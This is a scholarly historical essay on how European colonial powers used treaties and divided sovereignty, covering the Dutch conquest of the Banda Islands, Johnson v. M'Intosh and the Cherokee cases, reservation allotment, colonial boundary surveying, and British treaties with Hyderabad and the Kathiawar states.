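The Spice Islands, now the Maluku Islands of Indonesia, were then the world's only source of cloves, nutmeg and mace. The Company offered the same basic bargain throughout the islands. It would defend the islanders against the Spanish and Portuguese, and in return they would sell it their whole crop, forever, at a price the Company set. The sultanate of Ternate, which had just lost a war with Spain, accepted such terms in 1607.

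The Banda Islands, where nutmeg and mace grew, had less need for a protector. The Portuguese had never established a military presence there and traded on the same footing as Javanese merchants. Banda had no king. Aristocrats called orangkayas, who generally owed their wealth to trade, met to settle quarrels between villages and to bargain with foreigners. The islanders had largely stopped growing their own food and relied on merchants who brought rice from Java and cloth from India. They got good terms by making these merchants compete with each other.

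When the Company failed to bring enough rice and cloth, the Bandanese sold their nutmeg to other buyers. The orangkayas, as Van Ittersum describes it, saw the Company as one more bidder, but the Company regarded these sales as breaches of contract.

In 1609 the Dutch admiral Pieter Verhoef arrived with a fleet and began building a fort on the island of Nera. The Company's directors, who expected a truce with Spain, had urged him to secure the spice islands by treaty or by force. Bandanese killed him in May. The Dutch completed the fort anyway and obtained a new treaty in August.

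Some of the islanders looked for another protector. In 1609 the English merchant William Keeling had suggested that they surrender their sovereignty to the king of England, and they had turned him down. In April 1616, with a Dutch assault about to begin, people on Pulo Way held a ceremony accepting James I as their protector. The Dutch conquered the island anyway. Eight months later the inhabitants of Pulo Run, many of them refugees from Pulo Way, repeated the ceremony and signed a treaty with the English East India Company.

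The Dutch meanwhile used treaties to consolidate what they had taken. They considered the people of Nera and Pulo Way Company subjects by right of conquest. They got communities on other islands to sign agreements that recognized this claim, promised nutmeg and helped to isolate Pulo Run. But in 1618, on Great Banda, which had most of the nutmeg trees, they could reach a truce with only one village, Selamon. Other villages there had sided with Pulo Run. Nobody had authority to sign for all the Bandanese, so it is doubtful that everyone the Company later punished for breaking a treaty had agreed to one.

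The Dutch and English companies signed a treaty of alliance in London in 1619. After that, the English merchants in the region did not dare to help the Bandanese. Two years later the Dutch governor-general, Jan Pieterszoon Coen, conquered Great Banda. He ordered the execution of 48 captured orangkayas after a trial, and sent about 789 of their relatives (old men, women and children) to work as slaves in Batavia, the Company's headquarters on Java.

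Van Ittersum puts the islands' original population at about 15,000 and the number left afterwards at about 1,000. Of the rest, many died in the fighting or starved, others escaped to neighboring islands, and the Company deported some of the survivors. The Company divided the farmland of Great Banda among European tenants, many of them its former soldiers, and brought in slaves from all over Asia to grow the nutmeg.

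According to Weststeijn (2025) in *From Batavia to Starbase*, the Company generally wanted control of trade rather than land for settlers. It preferred scattered forts and commercial rights, and largely left local states in place around them. He thinks it destroyed Bandanese society to remove an obstacle to its monopoly. This fits the treaties, which were about selling crops. Their limited aims did little to protect the weaker party, since the Company ended up with the land, the government and the crop.

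Europeans made bargains of this kind with one another too. In 1585 the Dutch rebels against Spain gave Elizabeth I of England a share of their government in exchange for protection. She agreed to send troops, and in return she got garrisons in two Dutch ports and seats on the council that directed the war. Her commander, the Earl of Leicester, tried to seize several Dutch towns in 1587. But England kept needing the Dutch as allies, and it gave back the ports for a cash payment in 1616, the year the Company conquered Pulo Way. A rule that singled out non-Europeans can't explain why the two cases began with similar terms, and the difference in strength explains much of why they ended so differently.

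The 1619 alliance between two European companies deprived the Bandanese, who were not part of it, of their only European support. A stronger version of the dual-order thesis would need this sort of link between peace among rivals and domination of others. The link is partial, though, because the Company had wanted Great Banda before the alliance. A Dutch force had invaded the island in 1618, and the islanders had driven it off. The agreement made the later conquest easier.

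### Javanese rulers and regents

On Java the Dutch made more use of local rulers and tried less hard to replace them. The Company took sides in wars of succession and gained influence from the candidates it backed. But when the Dutch state took over the bankrupt Company's possessions in 1800, the courts of Yogyakarta and Surakarta in south-central Java were still independent in practice.

Britain occupied Java in 1811 and made its own treaties with the two courts. *Sovereignty and Treaties as Colonial Instruments* calls these treaties "legal pantomimes". It argues that the British wrote them to convince the East India Company's directors, Parliament and the Crown in London that wars of aggression had been defensive.

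After the Dutch returned, they governed much of Java through regents, Javanese nobles who ran their districts under the supervision of a Dutch official. *Creating Indonesia, 1893–1952* describes the same method in the early twentieth century, when the colonial government rewarded cooperative nobles on Java and Sumatra with money. Keene argues in his doctoral thesis that divided sovereignty was an important part of this administration.

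That describes a sultan who had given up control of foreign policy but still judged his own subjects. It fits a regent less well, because the Dutch paid him and could dismiss him, which made him closer to an official than to a partial sovereign. Even outside Java, where the Dutch were still making treaties with rulers in 1898, the agreements could be very short and there was very little sovereignty left to divide. A standard form drafted that year had three points: the ruler accepted Dutch sovereignty, gave up contact with foreign powers and promised to obey the colonial government.

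### Alexandrowicz against Bull

The lawyer Charles Alexandrowicz interpreted the treaty record much more favorably. In *An Introduction to the History of the Law of Nations in the East Indies* (1967), he argued that from the sixteenth to the eighteenth century Europeans treated Asian rulers as sovereigns under a law of nations that applied to everyone. They sent envoys, asked for permission to trade and signed treaties that they expected both sides to keep. Lawyers such as Grotius, who thought natural law applied to all peoples, supplied the theory. In his view, nineteenth-century lawyers changed this by restricting the law of nations to European states, which lowered the status of Asian states that earlier lawyers had recognized.

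Bull thought Alexandrowicz had mistaken a theory for a working society, though he did not deny that the treaties existed or that Europeans had often dealt with Asian rulers as equals. Natural lawyers might say that all mankind formed one community, but Europeans and Asians had no agreed rules and institutions that both regarded as their own. They could make treaties without sharing a legal system, and in Bull's terms they formed a states-system at most, rather than a society.

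Banda is good evidence for Bull's side, since the parties had such different ideas of what they had agreed to. But it is a weak test of Alexandrowicz's claim, because the Bandanese had no central government. His argument is more plausible for large monarchies that had their own diplomatic traditions and could insist on them.

Keene disagrees with both Alexandrowicz and Bull. He can accept that Europeans recognized Asian rulers as sovereigns, but he does not think this made them equals. A company could sign a treaty with a sultan and use it to acquire the sultan's control over trade or war. Rulers thus lost their equal standing through some of the documents that Alexandrowicz read as proof of it. Against Bull, Keene holds that a legal order can exist without a society of equal states.

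The reply to Alexandrowicz works well for the seventeenth century, and the Spice Islands illustrate it well. The reply to Bull is weaker for that period. An order in Keene's sense needs rules that its participants know, but the orangkayas seem to have followed the rules of an open market. The contracts may have had a settled meaning for Dutch officials and for the English who disputed them in London and The Hague, but that does not show that the Bandanese belonged to the same order, except as people to whom others applied it.

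### European weakness in Asia

J. C. Sharman, an international relations scholar, argues in *Empires of the Weak* (2019) that before about 1750 Europeans usually couldn't choose how to treat Asian rulers, though the argument so far assumes they could. They had no general military advantage over the great Asian powers, particularly on land. Their expeditions were small, and private companies rather than royal armies did much of the fighting. Europeans prospered by controlling sea routes that the land empires cared less about, and by deferring to those empires almost everywhere else.

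Japan is the most useful comparison, because the Dutch East India Company opened its first trading post there in 1609, the same year it fortified Nera. Company representatives traveled to the court of the shogun, Japan's military ruler, to offer gifts and bow before him. Japan stopped Dutch trade after Japanese merchants quarreled with Pieter Nuyts, the Company's governor on Taiwan. The Company eventually handed Nuyts over, and he spent several years in Japanese custody. From 1641 the Japanese confined Dutch traders to a small artificial island in Nagasaki harbor, and the Company accepted this to keep trading.

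Other Asian powers could be just as firm. In 1662 the Chinese commander Zheng Chenggong expelled the Dutch from Taiwan. The English East India Company went to war with the Mughal emperor Aurangzeb in 1686, lost, and had to ask his pardon and pay a fine.

The Company was submissive in Japan and merciless on Banda in the same years, under the same directors and with the same lawyer's arguments available. The obvious difference between the two cases is what each side could do to the other. If Europeans had been following a principle of sovereign equality, the Company should have respected the Bandanese even though they were too weak to force it to. Nor does a principle of European superiority fit, since the Company's officials should then have found it intolerable to bow to the shogun. Van Ittersum, who is describing a Dutch victory, makes the compatible point that Europeans struggled to get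 a foothold in many parts of the world, but not on Banda.

Power can't be the whole explanation, because the Company kept making treaties with islanders whom it was also conquering. Most likely it wanted the treaties partly as evidence against other Europeans. The English had their own treaty with Pulo Run, and both companies sent negotiators to argue about who had the better title. The British treaties on Java two centuries later were also meant for readers in London. In both places the legal forms seem to have done more to settle claims among Europeans than to protect the Asian party. This gives Keene some support, since law mattered among Europeans in a way that it didn't between them and the people they ruled. But it falls well short of showing that there were two established sets of rules.

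Stronger evidence that Europeans acted on principle would be a case in which they kept a promise, against their own interests, to a ruler too weak to punish them for breaking it. They did not do this on Banda. Their conduct toward powerful Asian states is little evidence of principle, because fear and respect would have led them to behave in much the same way.

Sharman's evidence also limits how early the second half of Keene's thesis can apply. Most of seventeenth-century Asia was not under a European imperial system. European enclaves survived with the permission of Asian governments, and a European company ruled in only a few places, such as the Spice Islands. The thesis is better supported after 1750, when the balance of power began to shift, and Keene dates the full division of the world to a century after that.

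### Whether colonial officials used Grotius

In his review essay *The Fifty Years' Rift* (2004), David Armitage praises Keene's reading of Grotius but objects that Keene does not show how Grotius's ideas reached later colonial governments. Armitage says Keene's case would be stronger if anyone had invoked Grotius's early account of divided sovereignty to justify nineteenth-century indirect rule or the mandates, the territories that the League of Nations later assigned to other governments to administer.

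Grotius wrote most directly about the Company in a treatise that stayed in manuscript until 1868, so earlier officials can't have learned anything from it. They could have read *De Jure Belli ac Pacis*, which went through many editions and contains the same basic theory. But they could also have met the idea of divided sovereignty without reading Grotius, since the Holy Roman Empire had worked that way until 1806. By 1864, when Maine wrote that sovereignty was divisible, European lawyers had several reasons to know this.

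Jeffery (2004) raises a related objection to how scholars use Grotius's name. She argues that the "Grotian tradition" was historically a moral tradition, which writers on international law carried on, rather than a tradition of thought about international society. Her argument counts more against Bull, who took his picture of international society from Grotius, but it is also a reason to be cautious about tracing any modern practice back to Grotius.

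In *Colonialism, imperialism and extra-European international politics*, the third chapter of his 2002 book, Keene calls the later practices "radical extensions" of Grotius's position and doubts that Grotius would have endorsed them without qualification. He claims that a close relationship developed over time between the theory and colonial practice, and that the theory had more in common with that practice than with the European states-system. The two could be similar even if no succession of readers passed Grotius's ideas on to later colonizers. In the early seventeenth century, the connection was direct, because Grotius drafted the Company's letters and negotiated on its behalf.

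So Armitage's objection counts against any suggestion that colonial governments divided sovereignty because of Grotius, but it does little to weaken the claim that they divided it, which rests on treaties and administrative records. To show that these governments were following a common rule, a historian would do better to look at what officials copied from one treaty to the next and which precedents they cited when they disagreed.

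Armitage also thinks that Keene generalizes from too few colonies. He argues that divided sovereignty hardly describes what Europeans did in Latin America, Australia or much of Africa, though neither does undivided sovereignty. Keene can partly answer this with the second colonial practice he describes, the appropriation of land. A settler who claimed that land had no owner did not need a treaty with a local ruler, or a share of that ruler's powers, before taking it.

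## European claims and Indigenous land in North America

Grotius gave such a settler's claim some support, though less than later writers did. In *De Jure Belli ac Pacis* he supposes that people once held the earth in common and came to own parts of it by agreement, either by dividing it up or by accepting that whoever first occupied a thing could keep it. Land nobody has occupied is therefore open to the first taker. Grotius also lets foreigners settle on waste land inside another people's territory, because he doesn't think a people fully owns land it leaves uncultivated. But that people still governs the land, so a newcomer who gained a farm this way would have to obey the local ruler. As he had in Portugal's case, Grotius rejects claims by discovery to land that already has owners, even if they are wicked or have false beliefs about God.

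Colonists in North America found little land that was unoccupied in this sense. To take much of the continent, they needed a right to uncultivated land without having to obey the people already there. Keene thinks Grotius remained important partly because he was useful to people who claimed that individuals had such a right under the law of nations. In his doctoral thesis, Keene traces this idea and the idea of divided sovereignty through the westward expansion of the United States.

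John Locke, an English philosopher who had worked as secretary to the owners of the Carolina colony, made a stronger argument in his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689). Locke reasons that everyone owns his labor, so a person who works on something held in common makes it his own. He needs nobody's consent, as long as he leaves enough for others and lets nothing spoil. An American Indian who kills a deer owns the deer while the forest stays common, but someone who clears and plants part of the forest owns that ground. Locke adds that farmed land yields at least ten times as much as wild land, so the farmer leaves everyone else better off.

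Grotius thought people come to own land by agreement, so a colonist applying his theory would have to find out what the people living there had agreed to. Under Locke's theory that people come to own land by labor, a colonist only had to look at how they used it, and colonists often did this carelessly. Many peoples of eastern North America, including the Cherokee and the Haudenosaunee (whom the English called the Iroquois), grew maize, beans and squash in large fields, so by Locke's test they owned at least those fields.

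In *Beyond Settler Colonialism*, Prior (2019) points out that Locke did not think conquest could found a government. On a Lockean account, settlers would acquire America by farming it. Prior objects that this is too far from what happened, since colonists fought, negotiated with and bought land from powerful Indigenous confederacies. He calls the picture of farmers displacing savages in a wilderness a myth. The objection is fair as history, but officials could still use the myth to justify what they had obtained in other ways.

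Vattel asserted the equality of sovereigns and defended colonial appropriation in the same book. He argued that peoples who lived by hunting over huge areas claimed more land than they needed, and that crowded European nations could lawfully settle part of it. He condemned the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru, so he did not extend this argument to all non-Europeans. European nobles also kept large forests for hunting, but lawyers did not treat those forests as open to settlers from neighboring countries.

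### The discovery rule in Johnson v. M'Intosh

In 1773 and 1775, land speculators bought large tracts in what is now Illinois and Indiana from chiefs of the Illinois and Piankeshaw nations. Decades later, the speculators' successors sued William M'Intosh, who had bought land in the region from the United States government. Nobody from either nation took part in the case. Both sides accepted that the chiefs had authority to sell and that their peoples rightfully possessed the land, but the Supreme Court ruled that American courts would not uphold a title that private buyers got from the two nations.

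In *Johnson & Graham v. M'Intosh* (1823), Chief Justice Marshall based his decision on a rule that he thought European governments had made for themselves. They all wanted American land, so they needed a principle to prevent conflicting settlements and wars with each other. They agreed that discovery gave title, against all other European governments, to the government whose subjects made the discovery. That government could complete its title by taking possession.

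Marshall then reasoned from this rule to the position of the people who already lived there:

1. If no other European government could acquire the land, the discoverer had the sole right to acquire it from the inhabitants.
2. The discoverer and the inhabitants would settle the relations between them, and no other European power could interfere.
3. The inhabitants remained the rightful occupants, with a legal claim to keep the land and use it as they chose.
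4. But they could no longer sell it to whomever they pleased, and they lost part of their sovereignty.

This rule restrained Europeans in their dealings with one another, because it required France to stay out of land that England had claimed first. It also left the people who lived on that land with only one lawful buyer. They could refuse to sell, but they could not seek a better offer from anyone else, and no outside government was supposed to object if the buyer treated them badly.

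The last step doesn't follow from the others. If France promises England not to buy land from the Piankeshaw, a French purchase breaks that promise. The Piankeshaw promised nothing, so it is hard to see how they lost the power to sell. Marshall admitted it was extravagant to turn the discovery of an inhabited country into a conquest. But he said a court could not question this principle, because Americans had acquired the country on it and most of their property depended on it.

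Marshall cited as an example the peace treaty of 1763, in which France and Britain divided their American claims along the Mississippi. Britain gave up its claims west of the river, where it possessed no land. Marshall thought it had still surrendered the right to acquire land there. If Britain had later tried to buy some from its Indigenous owners, France would have treated the attempt as an invasion.

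Marshall's opinion is unusually direct evidence that Europeans and their descendants applied different rules to different peoples, because he knowingly wrote an exception into law. Under the ordinary law of conquest, he explained, conquered people keep their property and the new ruler governs them as fairly as his old subjects. He then said this law could not apply to Indians, whom he described as fierce savages living mainly from the forest. He conceded that the limit on their power to sell their land might be "opposed to natural right, and to the usages of civilized nations". England had also broken the ordinary rule in Ireland, so the difference in practice was less clear than Marshall suggested.

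Marshall's history is less reliable. He claimed that European governments had universally recognized the discovery rule, and he read it back into the English king's 1496 commission to John Cabot to take possession of countries unknown to Christians. That document does separate Christian owners from others, long before anybody wrote of a family of civilized nations. But many colonists bought land directly from Indigenous nations and defended their titles on that basis. Prior notes that land speculators upheld Indigenous ownership to challenge the Crown's. Marshall discussed several such purchases and explained each one away. Like Heeren's history of the European states-system, his account presented a disputed past as a settled rule that suited a later government.

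Marshall didn't need the broad discovery rule to decide the case. He also argued that someone who buys land in an Indian nation's territory holds it under that nation's laws, so the nation can cancel the grant. The Illinois and Piankeshaw had later ceded the same land to the United States without setting aside the speculators' share, which suggested that they had cancelled the speculators' grant. This reasoning would have defeated the speculators while treating the two nations as governments with full authority over their land. But later courts took up the discovery rule. According to the University of Minnesota Law Library's *Johnson v. M'Intosh*, the decision is still good law, and courts regularly cite it in disputes over Native American land.

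### Bargaining between France and Britain

A European empire's legal monopoly on buying Indigenous land was worth little while a rival empire was willing to arm the owners. For much of the century before 1763, some Indigenous nations between the French in Canada and the English on the coast could bargain with both, as Siam later did with the same two powers.

The Haudenosaunee did this with particular success. After wars between colonists and Indigenous nations in Virginia and New England, the English Crown joined the Haudenosaunee in 1677 in an alliance known as the Covenant Chain. Prior treats such diplomacy as a main source of colonial sovereignty, because colonies learned to make war, peace and alliances by dealing with Indigenous nations, often according to Haudenosaunee ceremony. James Logan, a Pennsylvania official, warned William Penn in 1702, "If we lose the Iroquois, we are gone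 by land".

In the summer of 1701 the Haudenosaunee made two agreements. At Montreal they made peace with France and its Indigenous allies and promised to stay neutral in wars between France and England. At Albany they gave the English king a deed to a vast hunting territory around the Great Lakes and asked him to protect their right to hunt there. By then, France's allies had driven the Haudenosaunee out of much of this territory. The deed gave the English a paper claim to use against France and a reason to support the Haudenosaunee against their rivals.

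This rivalry brought Indigenous nations regular presents, arms and a choice of traders. It could also help them keep land. In 1754 Pennsylvania bought a huge area reaching west of the Allegheny Mountains from Haudenosaunee negotiators, without the consent of the Delaware and Shawnee who lived in much of it. Many of them then fought on the French side. At Easton in 1758, Pennsylvania gave back the western part of the purchase, and British envoys assured the Ohio nations that the army had come only to drive out the French. The Ohio nations stopped helping France, whose troops soon blew up Fort Duquesne, their main post in the region. Britain had made this concession because it needed the Ohio nations' cooperation, which the French might otherwise have kept. But once the French had gone, Britain built a larger fort on the same site.

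The benefits depended heavily on where people lived. France was too far away to be much help to the Wampanoag and their allies in southern New England, whom English colonists crushed in 1675–76. Nations that could bargain still lived through the empires' wars, often on their own land, and came to depend on European gunpowder. Haudenosaunee success sometimes came at the expense of other Indigenous peoples, as the sale of 1754 shows.

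France gave up Canada and its claims east of the Mississippi in 1763, and passed its claims west of the river to Spain. The Indigenous nations whose land changed hands on paper were not parties to the treaty. An Ojibwe leader had already told an English trader that Britain had conquered the French but not his people. Many British officials disagreed. Thomas Hutchinson, a Massachusetts politician and historian, thought nothing now prevented gradual colonial expansion to the Pacific.

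British commanders began cutting presents and restricting gunpowder after they beat the French in Canada, before the treaty. In the spring of 1763 a coalition that included the Odawa leader Pontiac went to war and captured eight British forts. Britain soon restored some of the presents. That October a royal proclamation reserved the land west of the Appalachians for Indigenous nations and barred colonists from settling there or buying it privately. Marshall later explained that the Crown had to calm these nations' fears for their property because they were "too powerful and brave not to be dreaded".

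Indigenous nations therefore still had some power after losing France, but they had to use it differently. They could no longer get better terms by threatening to help the French, and had to make British rule expensive by fighting. The proclamation protected them only as long as the Crown was willing and able to restrain its colonists, whose resentment of that restraint contributed to the American Revolution.

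After American independence, Britain kept forts on the American side of the Great Lakes and supplied Indigenous nations that were resisting the United States. But in 1794, when American troops defeated a coalition of those nations at Fallen Timbers in Ohio, the commander of a nearby British fort shut its gates to the retreating warriors. Britain did not want another war with the United States. The two governments' restraint toward each other deprived the coalition of an ally when it most needed one. This comes much closer than anything in 1763 to showing that peace between rivals helped cause the domination of others. Britain had ended its rivalry with France by winning a war, so the peace of 1763 mainly shows the danger to Indigenous nations of having only one empire to deal with.

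American officials understood the advantage this gave them. In 1789 Henry Knox, the secretary of war, advised President Washington against conquering the nations north of the Ohio River. He thought such a war would damage the country's reputation for justice, spread to other nations and cost too much. He also accepted that tribes had a right to their land, so taking it without a just war would violate the law of nations. He recommended buying the land gradually over fifty years. He expected the game to disappear as settlers came closer, and the owners would then "be willing to sell further tracts for small considerations".

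So Knox did apply the law of nations to Indigenous peoples, but it limited the methods he would recommend without changing the outcome he wanted. His plan also made the argument about uncultivated land partly self-fulfilling, because settlers would first make the hunting grounds useless for hunting.

### The Cherokee cases

By the 1820s the Cherokee Nation had farms, a newspaper, a written constitution and treaties with the United States. Georgia claimed the Nation's land within its borders and passed laws to abolish Cherokee government there. The Nation asked the Supreme Court to stop Georgia, relying on the Court's power to hear cases between a state and a foreign state.

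In *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* (1831), Marshall agreed that the Cherokees were a state, in the sense of a distinct political society that could govern itself, but held that they were not a foreign state. He called Indian tribes "domestic dependent nations" and compared their relation to the United States to that of a ward to a guardian. The Court therefore refused to hear the case. The Cherokees had kept some powers of government but could not bring this suit to defend them, whereas under the Holy Roman Empire's divided sovereignty, the weaker party could take a stronger ruler to court.

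The dispute returned to the Court through Samuel Worcester, a missionary from New England. Georgia had sentenced him to four years' hard labor for living in the Cherokee Nation without a state license, and he could bring his case because he was an American citizen appealing a conviction. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), Marshall ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. Under the ruling, the Cherokees kept their land and internal government, while the federal government controlled their external relations and had the sole right to buy their land.

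Marshall also corrected his earlier reasoning about discovery, now saying that an agreement among Europeans could regulate their own competition but could not affect the rights of people already in possession. He said the discoverer's exclusive right to buy did not depend on denying the owner's right to sell. He cited Vattel for the principle that a weak state can accept a stronger one's protection without ceasing to be a state, a principle Grotius had also held. Marshall applied this European rule about unequal alliances to an Indigenous nation, which counts against the idea that Americans always kept the rules for European states separate from those for Indigenous peoples.

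The ruling did the Cherokees little good. Georgia kept Worcester in prison until 1833, and President Andrew Jackson, who wanted the southeastern nations to move west, did nothing to protect Cherokee land. In 1835 a small group with no authority from the Cherokee government signed a treaty with federal officials giving up the land. Most Cherokees protested, but the Senate ratified the treaty. In 1838 soldiers began to force about 16,000 people from their homes, and perhaps 4,000 died in the camps and on the journey west.

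This is close to the strongest evidence that restraint in one order did not carry over to the other. Somebody appealed to the European rule, and the country's highest court accepted it, but the governments with the power to apply it refused. Americans disagreed over removal, however. Many members of Congress had opposed Jackson's removal policy, and the House of Representatives had passed it by only five votes in 1830.

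### Dividing the reservations

Congress stopped making treaties with Indian tribes in 1871. In the General Allotment Act of 1887, usually called the Dawes Act, it began to break up the land that tribes still held in common. The president could divide a reservation into individual farms, usually 160 acres for the head of a family and less for other people. The government would hold each farm in trust for 25 years, so that the owner could not sell it, and then give him full title. The government could buy any remaining land and open it to settlers.

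Henry Dawes's reasons for allotment fit Keene's account of civilization as a purpose. In 1885 he praised the Cherokee Nation, by then rebuilt in what is now Oklahoma, for having no paupers and no debts. But he thought its people would make little more progress while they owned land in common, because they lacked the selfishness that he believed lay "at the bottom of civilization". Locke's followers had denied that Indians owned land they did not farm, but the Cherokees did farm, and Dawes objected to their common ownership. The original act exempted the Cherokees and several of their neighbors, but Congress extended allotment to them in the 1890s.

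Tribal land fell from about 138 million acres in 1887 to about 48 million in 1934, when Congress ended allotment. Most of the lost 90 million acres was "surplus" land that the government opened to others. Much of the rest belonged to individual owners who sold it or lost it for unpaid taxes after Congress made it easier to end the federal trust on their land early. Many reformers expected private property to protect Indians from further dispossession, but settlers who only wanted the land could also support allotment.

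Allotment also weakened the division of powers in *Worcester*. Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, objected that an 1867 treaty required three-quarters of the adult men to approve any sale of reservation land. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the Supreme Court held that Congress could override the treaty. The Court had already said the same about treaties with foreign countries, so the rule alone doesn't show discrimination. But a foreign government could retaliate or refuse to sign another treaty, while by 1903 the Kiowa could do very little.

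### Boundaries in the colonies and in Europe

Surveyors divided reservations, and colonists had been using surveyors to turn Indigenous land into private property since the early seventeenth century. Colonists also had them draw boundaries between colonies, at a time when European governments seldom fixed their own borders so precisely.

In *Mapping the Sovereign State*, Branch (2011) argues that Europeans used lines to claim territory in the Americas before they did so in Europe. In the Treaty of Tordesillas of 1494, Spain and Portugal divided lands beyond Europe along a line in the Atlantic. Treaties within Europe continued to define territory by listing places. When France and Spain agreed in 1659 to divide their territory at the Pyrenees, they still assigned particular towns to each king and did not draw an exact line until the late eighteenth century. Branch thinks linear borders became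 standard in Europe only with the settlement of 1815.

Branch attributes the change to printed maps based on latitude and longitude. Mapmakers could easily draw lines and fill the spaces with color, which also helped them sell maps to wealthy customers. They had no simple way to show a village that paid taxes to one ruler and answered to another's courts. Over several generations, rulers came to think of their authority as applying uniformly within a boundary. Governments claiming distant land in America had particular reason to rely on maps. Branch overstates the case when he adds that these governments did not recognize any existing authorities there as legitimate, since England made treaties with Indigenous nations.

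Goettlich (2021), in *The Colonial Origins of Modern Territoriality*, agrees that linear borders came early to the colonies but attributes them to property surveying. He examined the thirteen boundaries that England's mainland colonies first surveyed between 1657 and 1741. The surveyors of the earliest boundary are unknown, but every other team included someone with significant experience of surveying private property. He identified a property dispute behind eleven of the surveys. Very few maps with borders circulated in the colonies when the surveys began, and the first map published in New England, in 1677, showed only boundaries that surveyors had already located. His evidence makes Branch's explanation unlikely for these boundaries, though it could still be right about Europe.

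Goettlich also finds that the European empires usually left their frontiers with each other in America vague. After independence, the United States insisted on exact lines with Britain, Spain and Russia, and resisted European proposals for loosely defined Native American buffer states between its territory and theirs. Colonists could treat the land as unclaimed only by disregarding its existing owners. Some of those owners understood what surveyors were for. Haudenosaunee diplomats stopped the survey of the Mason-Dixon line between Pennsylvania and Maryland before it was finished, and other Indigenous people killed settlers who carried surveying instruments.

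These findings make it harder to claim that Europeans worked out the rules of modern statehood at home and later exported them. Exclusive territory with fixed borders seems central to the European order of equal sovereigns, yet English colonists were dividing land this way while German princes still shared powers with an emperor. The colonies' earlier use of such borders doesn't prove that European governments copied them, since new maps or surveying methods could have influenced both.

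But similar boundaries could serve different purposes. France and Spain divided the Pyrenees between them, each recognizing the other as the government on its side. In 1763, Britain and France drew a line down the Mississippi, dividing land that mostly belonged to people neither had consulted. According to Branch, France and Spain also drew their final border over the protests of local elites and used it to bring fairly independent communities under direct rule. In both places, governments that recognized each other made decisions for people who had no say, but Indigenous nations had their own governments, which Britain and France ignored. Branch still sees a real difference between hierarchy inside empires and relations among sovereign states. His argument therefore weakens the idea that the two orders had separate origins much more than it weakens Keene's claim that they had different rules.

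The American pattern did not hold everywhere. Goettlich and Branch (2021), in *Borders and Boundaries*, caution that until the late nineteenth century, European empires in the Eastern Hemisphere negotiated over space with non-Western governments in various terms, not only in terms of lines.

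## British rule through the Indian princely states

In India the British often took over some of a local ruler's powers while leaving the state's boundaries alone. In the 1920s, 562 princely states and estates still covered about two-fifths of India's area and held about a fifth of its people. British officials directly governed the rest, known as British India. Its laws did not apply in the states, but every prince was subject to paramountcy, the supremacy Britain claimed over them all.

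These figures come from the Indian States Committee (1929). The British government appointed its three members after a group of princes asked for an inquiry into their relationship with Britain. Only forty states had treaties. More had some other written grant or engagement, and Britain had recognized the rest in various ways. Treaties were therefore exceptional, but they are the most exact record of which powers changed hands.

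### What the Nizam of Hyderabad signed away

Hyderabad, in south-central India, was the most important of the states. In the 1790s its ruler, the Nizam, was nominally a governor for the Mughal emperor but had long been independent in practice. He had just lost a war to the Marathas, a confederacy to his west, and French officers commanded part of his army. Britain was at war with France, and the East India Company wanted those officers removed. It offered the Nizam a subsidiary alliance, under which a ruler paid for Company troops in his territory and accepted limits on his foreign relations.

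Briggs, in *The Nizam* (1861), printed both of the main treaties in full. In 1798 the Nizam agreed to take 6,000 of the Company's Indian infantry, at a cost of about 2.4 million rupees a year. In 1800 the two sides raised the force to 8,000 infantry and 1,000 cavalry. The Nizam paid for it by giving up the land he had gained from two wars against Mysore, his southern neighbor. Together the treaties divided the powers of government as follows:

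| Power | What the Company gained | What the Nizam kept |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign relations | He had to consult it before negotiating with anyone, could not attack another state, and had to accept its decision in disputes | A promise that the Company would not deal with the Marathas on important matters without his consent |
| Armed force | A permanent garrison under its own command, and a veto over his hiring of Europeans | His own army, much of which he had to contribute to any joint war |
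| Taxation | All revenue from the districts he gave up, and duty-free supplies for its troops | Taxes everywhere else, with Company troops to help against landholders who refused to pay |
| Courts | The surrender of deserters from its army, and of his French officers | Authority over his own subjects and servants |
| Succession | No stated power, only a duty to protect his heirs | A declaration that his children and relations were not the Company's concern |

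On paper, the Company had taken charge of the Nizam's external affairs and left nearly all internal affairs to him. In article 15 of the 1800 treaty, it declared that it had "no manner of concern" with his children, relations, subjects or servants, over whom he was absolute. In return for control of his external affairs, it promised to defend his territory as if it were its own.

But the Company's troops blurred the line between external and internal affairs, because they were there to fight rebels as well as invaders. If a landholder withheld taxes, they would help the Nizam only once it was clear that the landholder had really done so. The treaty didn't specify who would judge this. Since the Company commanded the troops, the Nizam had to convince its officers before he could use them against his own subjects.

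In 1804 the Company went further and pressed the next Nizam into accepting its candidate for chief minister. In 1815 it stepped in when his sons violently resisted his orders. By 1820 farming had declined and people were leaving the country, so the Company appointed British officers to supervise the district administration. The minister, the sons and the farmers all belonged to groups that article 15 had placed outside the Company's concern. The Indian States Committee recounted these episodes to show that British intervention was almost as old as the treaties, and in the same paragraph it maintained that Britain had observed them.

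Debt gave the British another hold over Hyderabad. Briggs, an official in Bombay, complained that Britain had once repaid a debt to the Nizam slowly and without interest, but charged him interest when he became the debtor. In 1853 the British pressed the Nizam to sign over the revenues of several districts. He hesitated, then signed after an English officer had spent days walking around the city's outer defenses with a telescope.

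### Maine's minute on Kathiawar

The Hyderabad treaties listed some powers, but little was written down for Kathiawar, a peninsula on the west coast with a couple of hundred states, some only a few acres in size. In the early 1860s the Bombay government argued that Kathiawar was British territory, which would have meant that British Indian law applied there. The governor-general wanted to reorganize the area without accepting that conclusion, and Henry Maine, the legal member of his council, gave an opinion on March 22, 1864. The memoir *Sir Henry Maine* reprints it with his other official papers.

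Maine concluded that Kathiawar was foreign territory. He held that sovereignty was a question of fact that depended on who had actually exercised power, so a claim nobody had enforced did not establish it. The East India Company's directors had also disclaimed sovereignty over Kathiawar in 1830, and Maine argued that a government could not admit that a neighbor was sovereign and later say it had been mistaken.

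That did not make its chiefs independent. Maine called rulers independent only if they held all the powers that make up sovereignty. Other rulers could hold some of them, because "sovereignty has always been regarded as divisible". His examples were the states of the old German Empire, the members of the later German Confederation, the Swiss cantons before 1848 and, more cautiously because of the Civil War, the American states.

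Independence, unlike sovereignty, could not be divided. India had rulers with every degree of sovereignty, but only the British government was independent. Maine thought officials had caused confusion by denying a state's independence when they were really discussing its sovereignty.

Maine inferred who held which powers in Kathiawar from how the British had behaved. They had left the chiefs some civil and criminal jurisdiction, several chiefs minted coins, and British laws had never applied. But the British had intervened so often that he thought they had acquired "an almost unlimited right of interference for the better order of the States". They could do nearly anything, as long as they acted in good faith for the benefit of the chiefs and people and did not impose British law.

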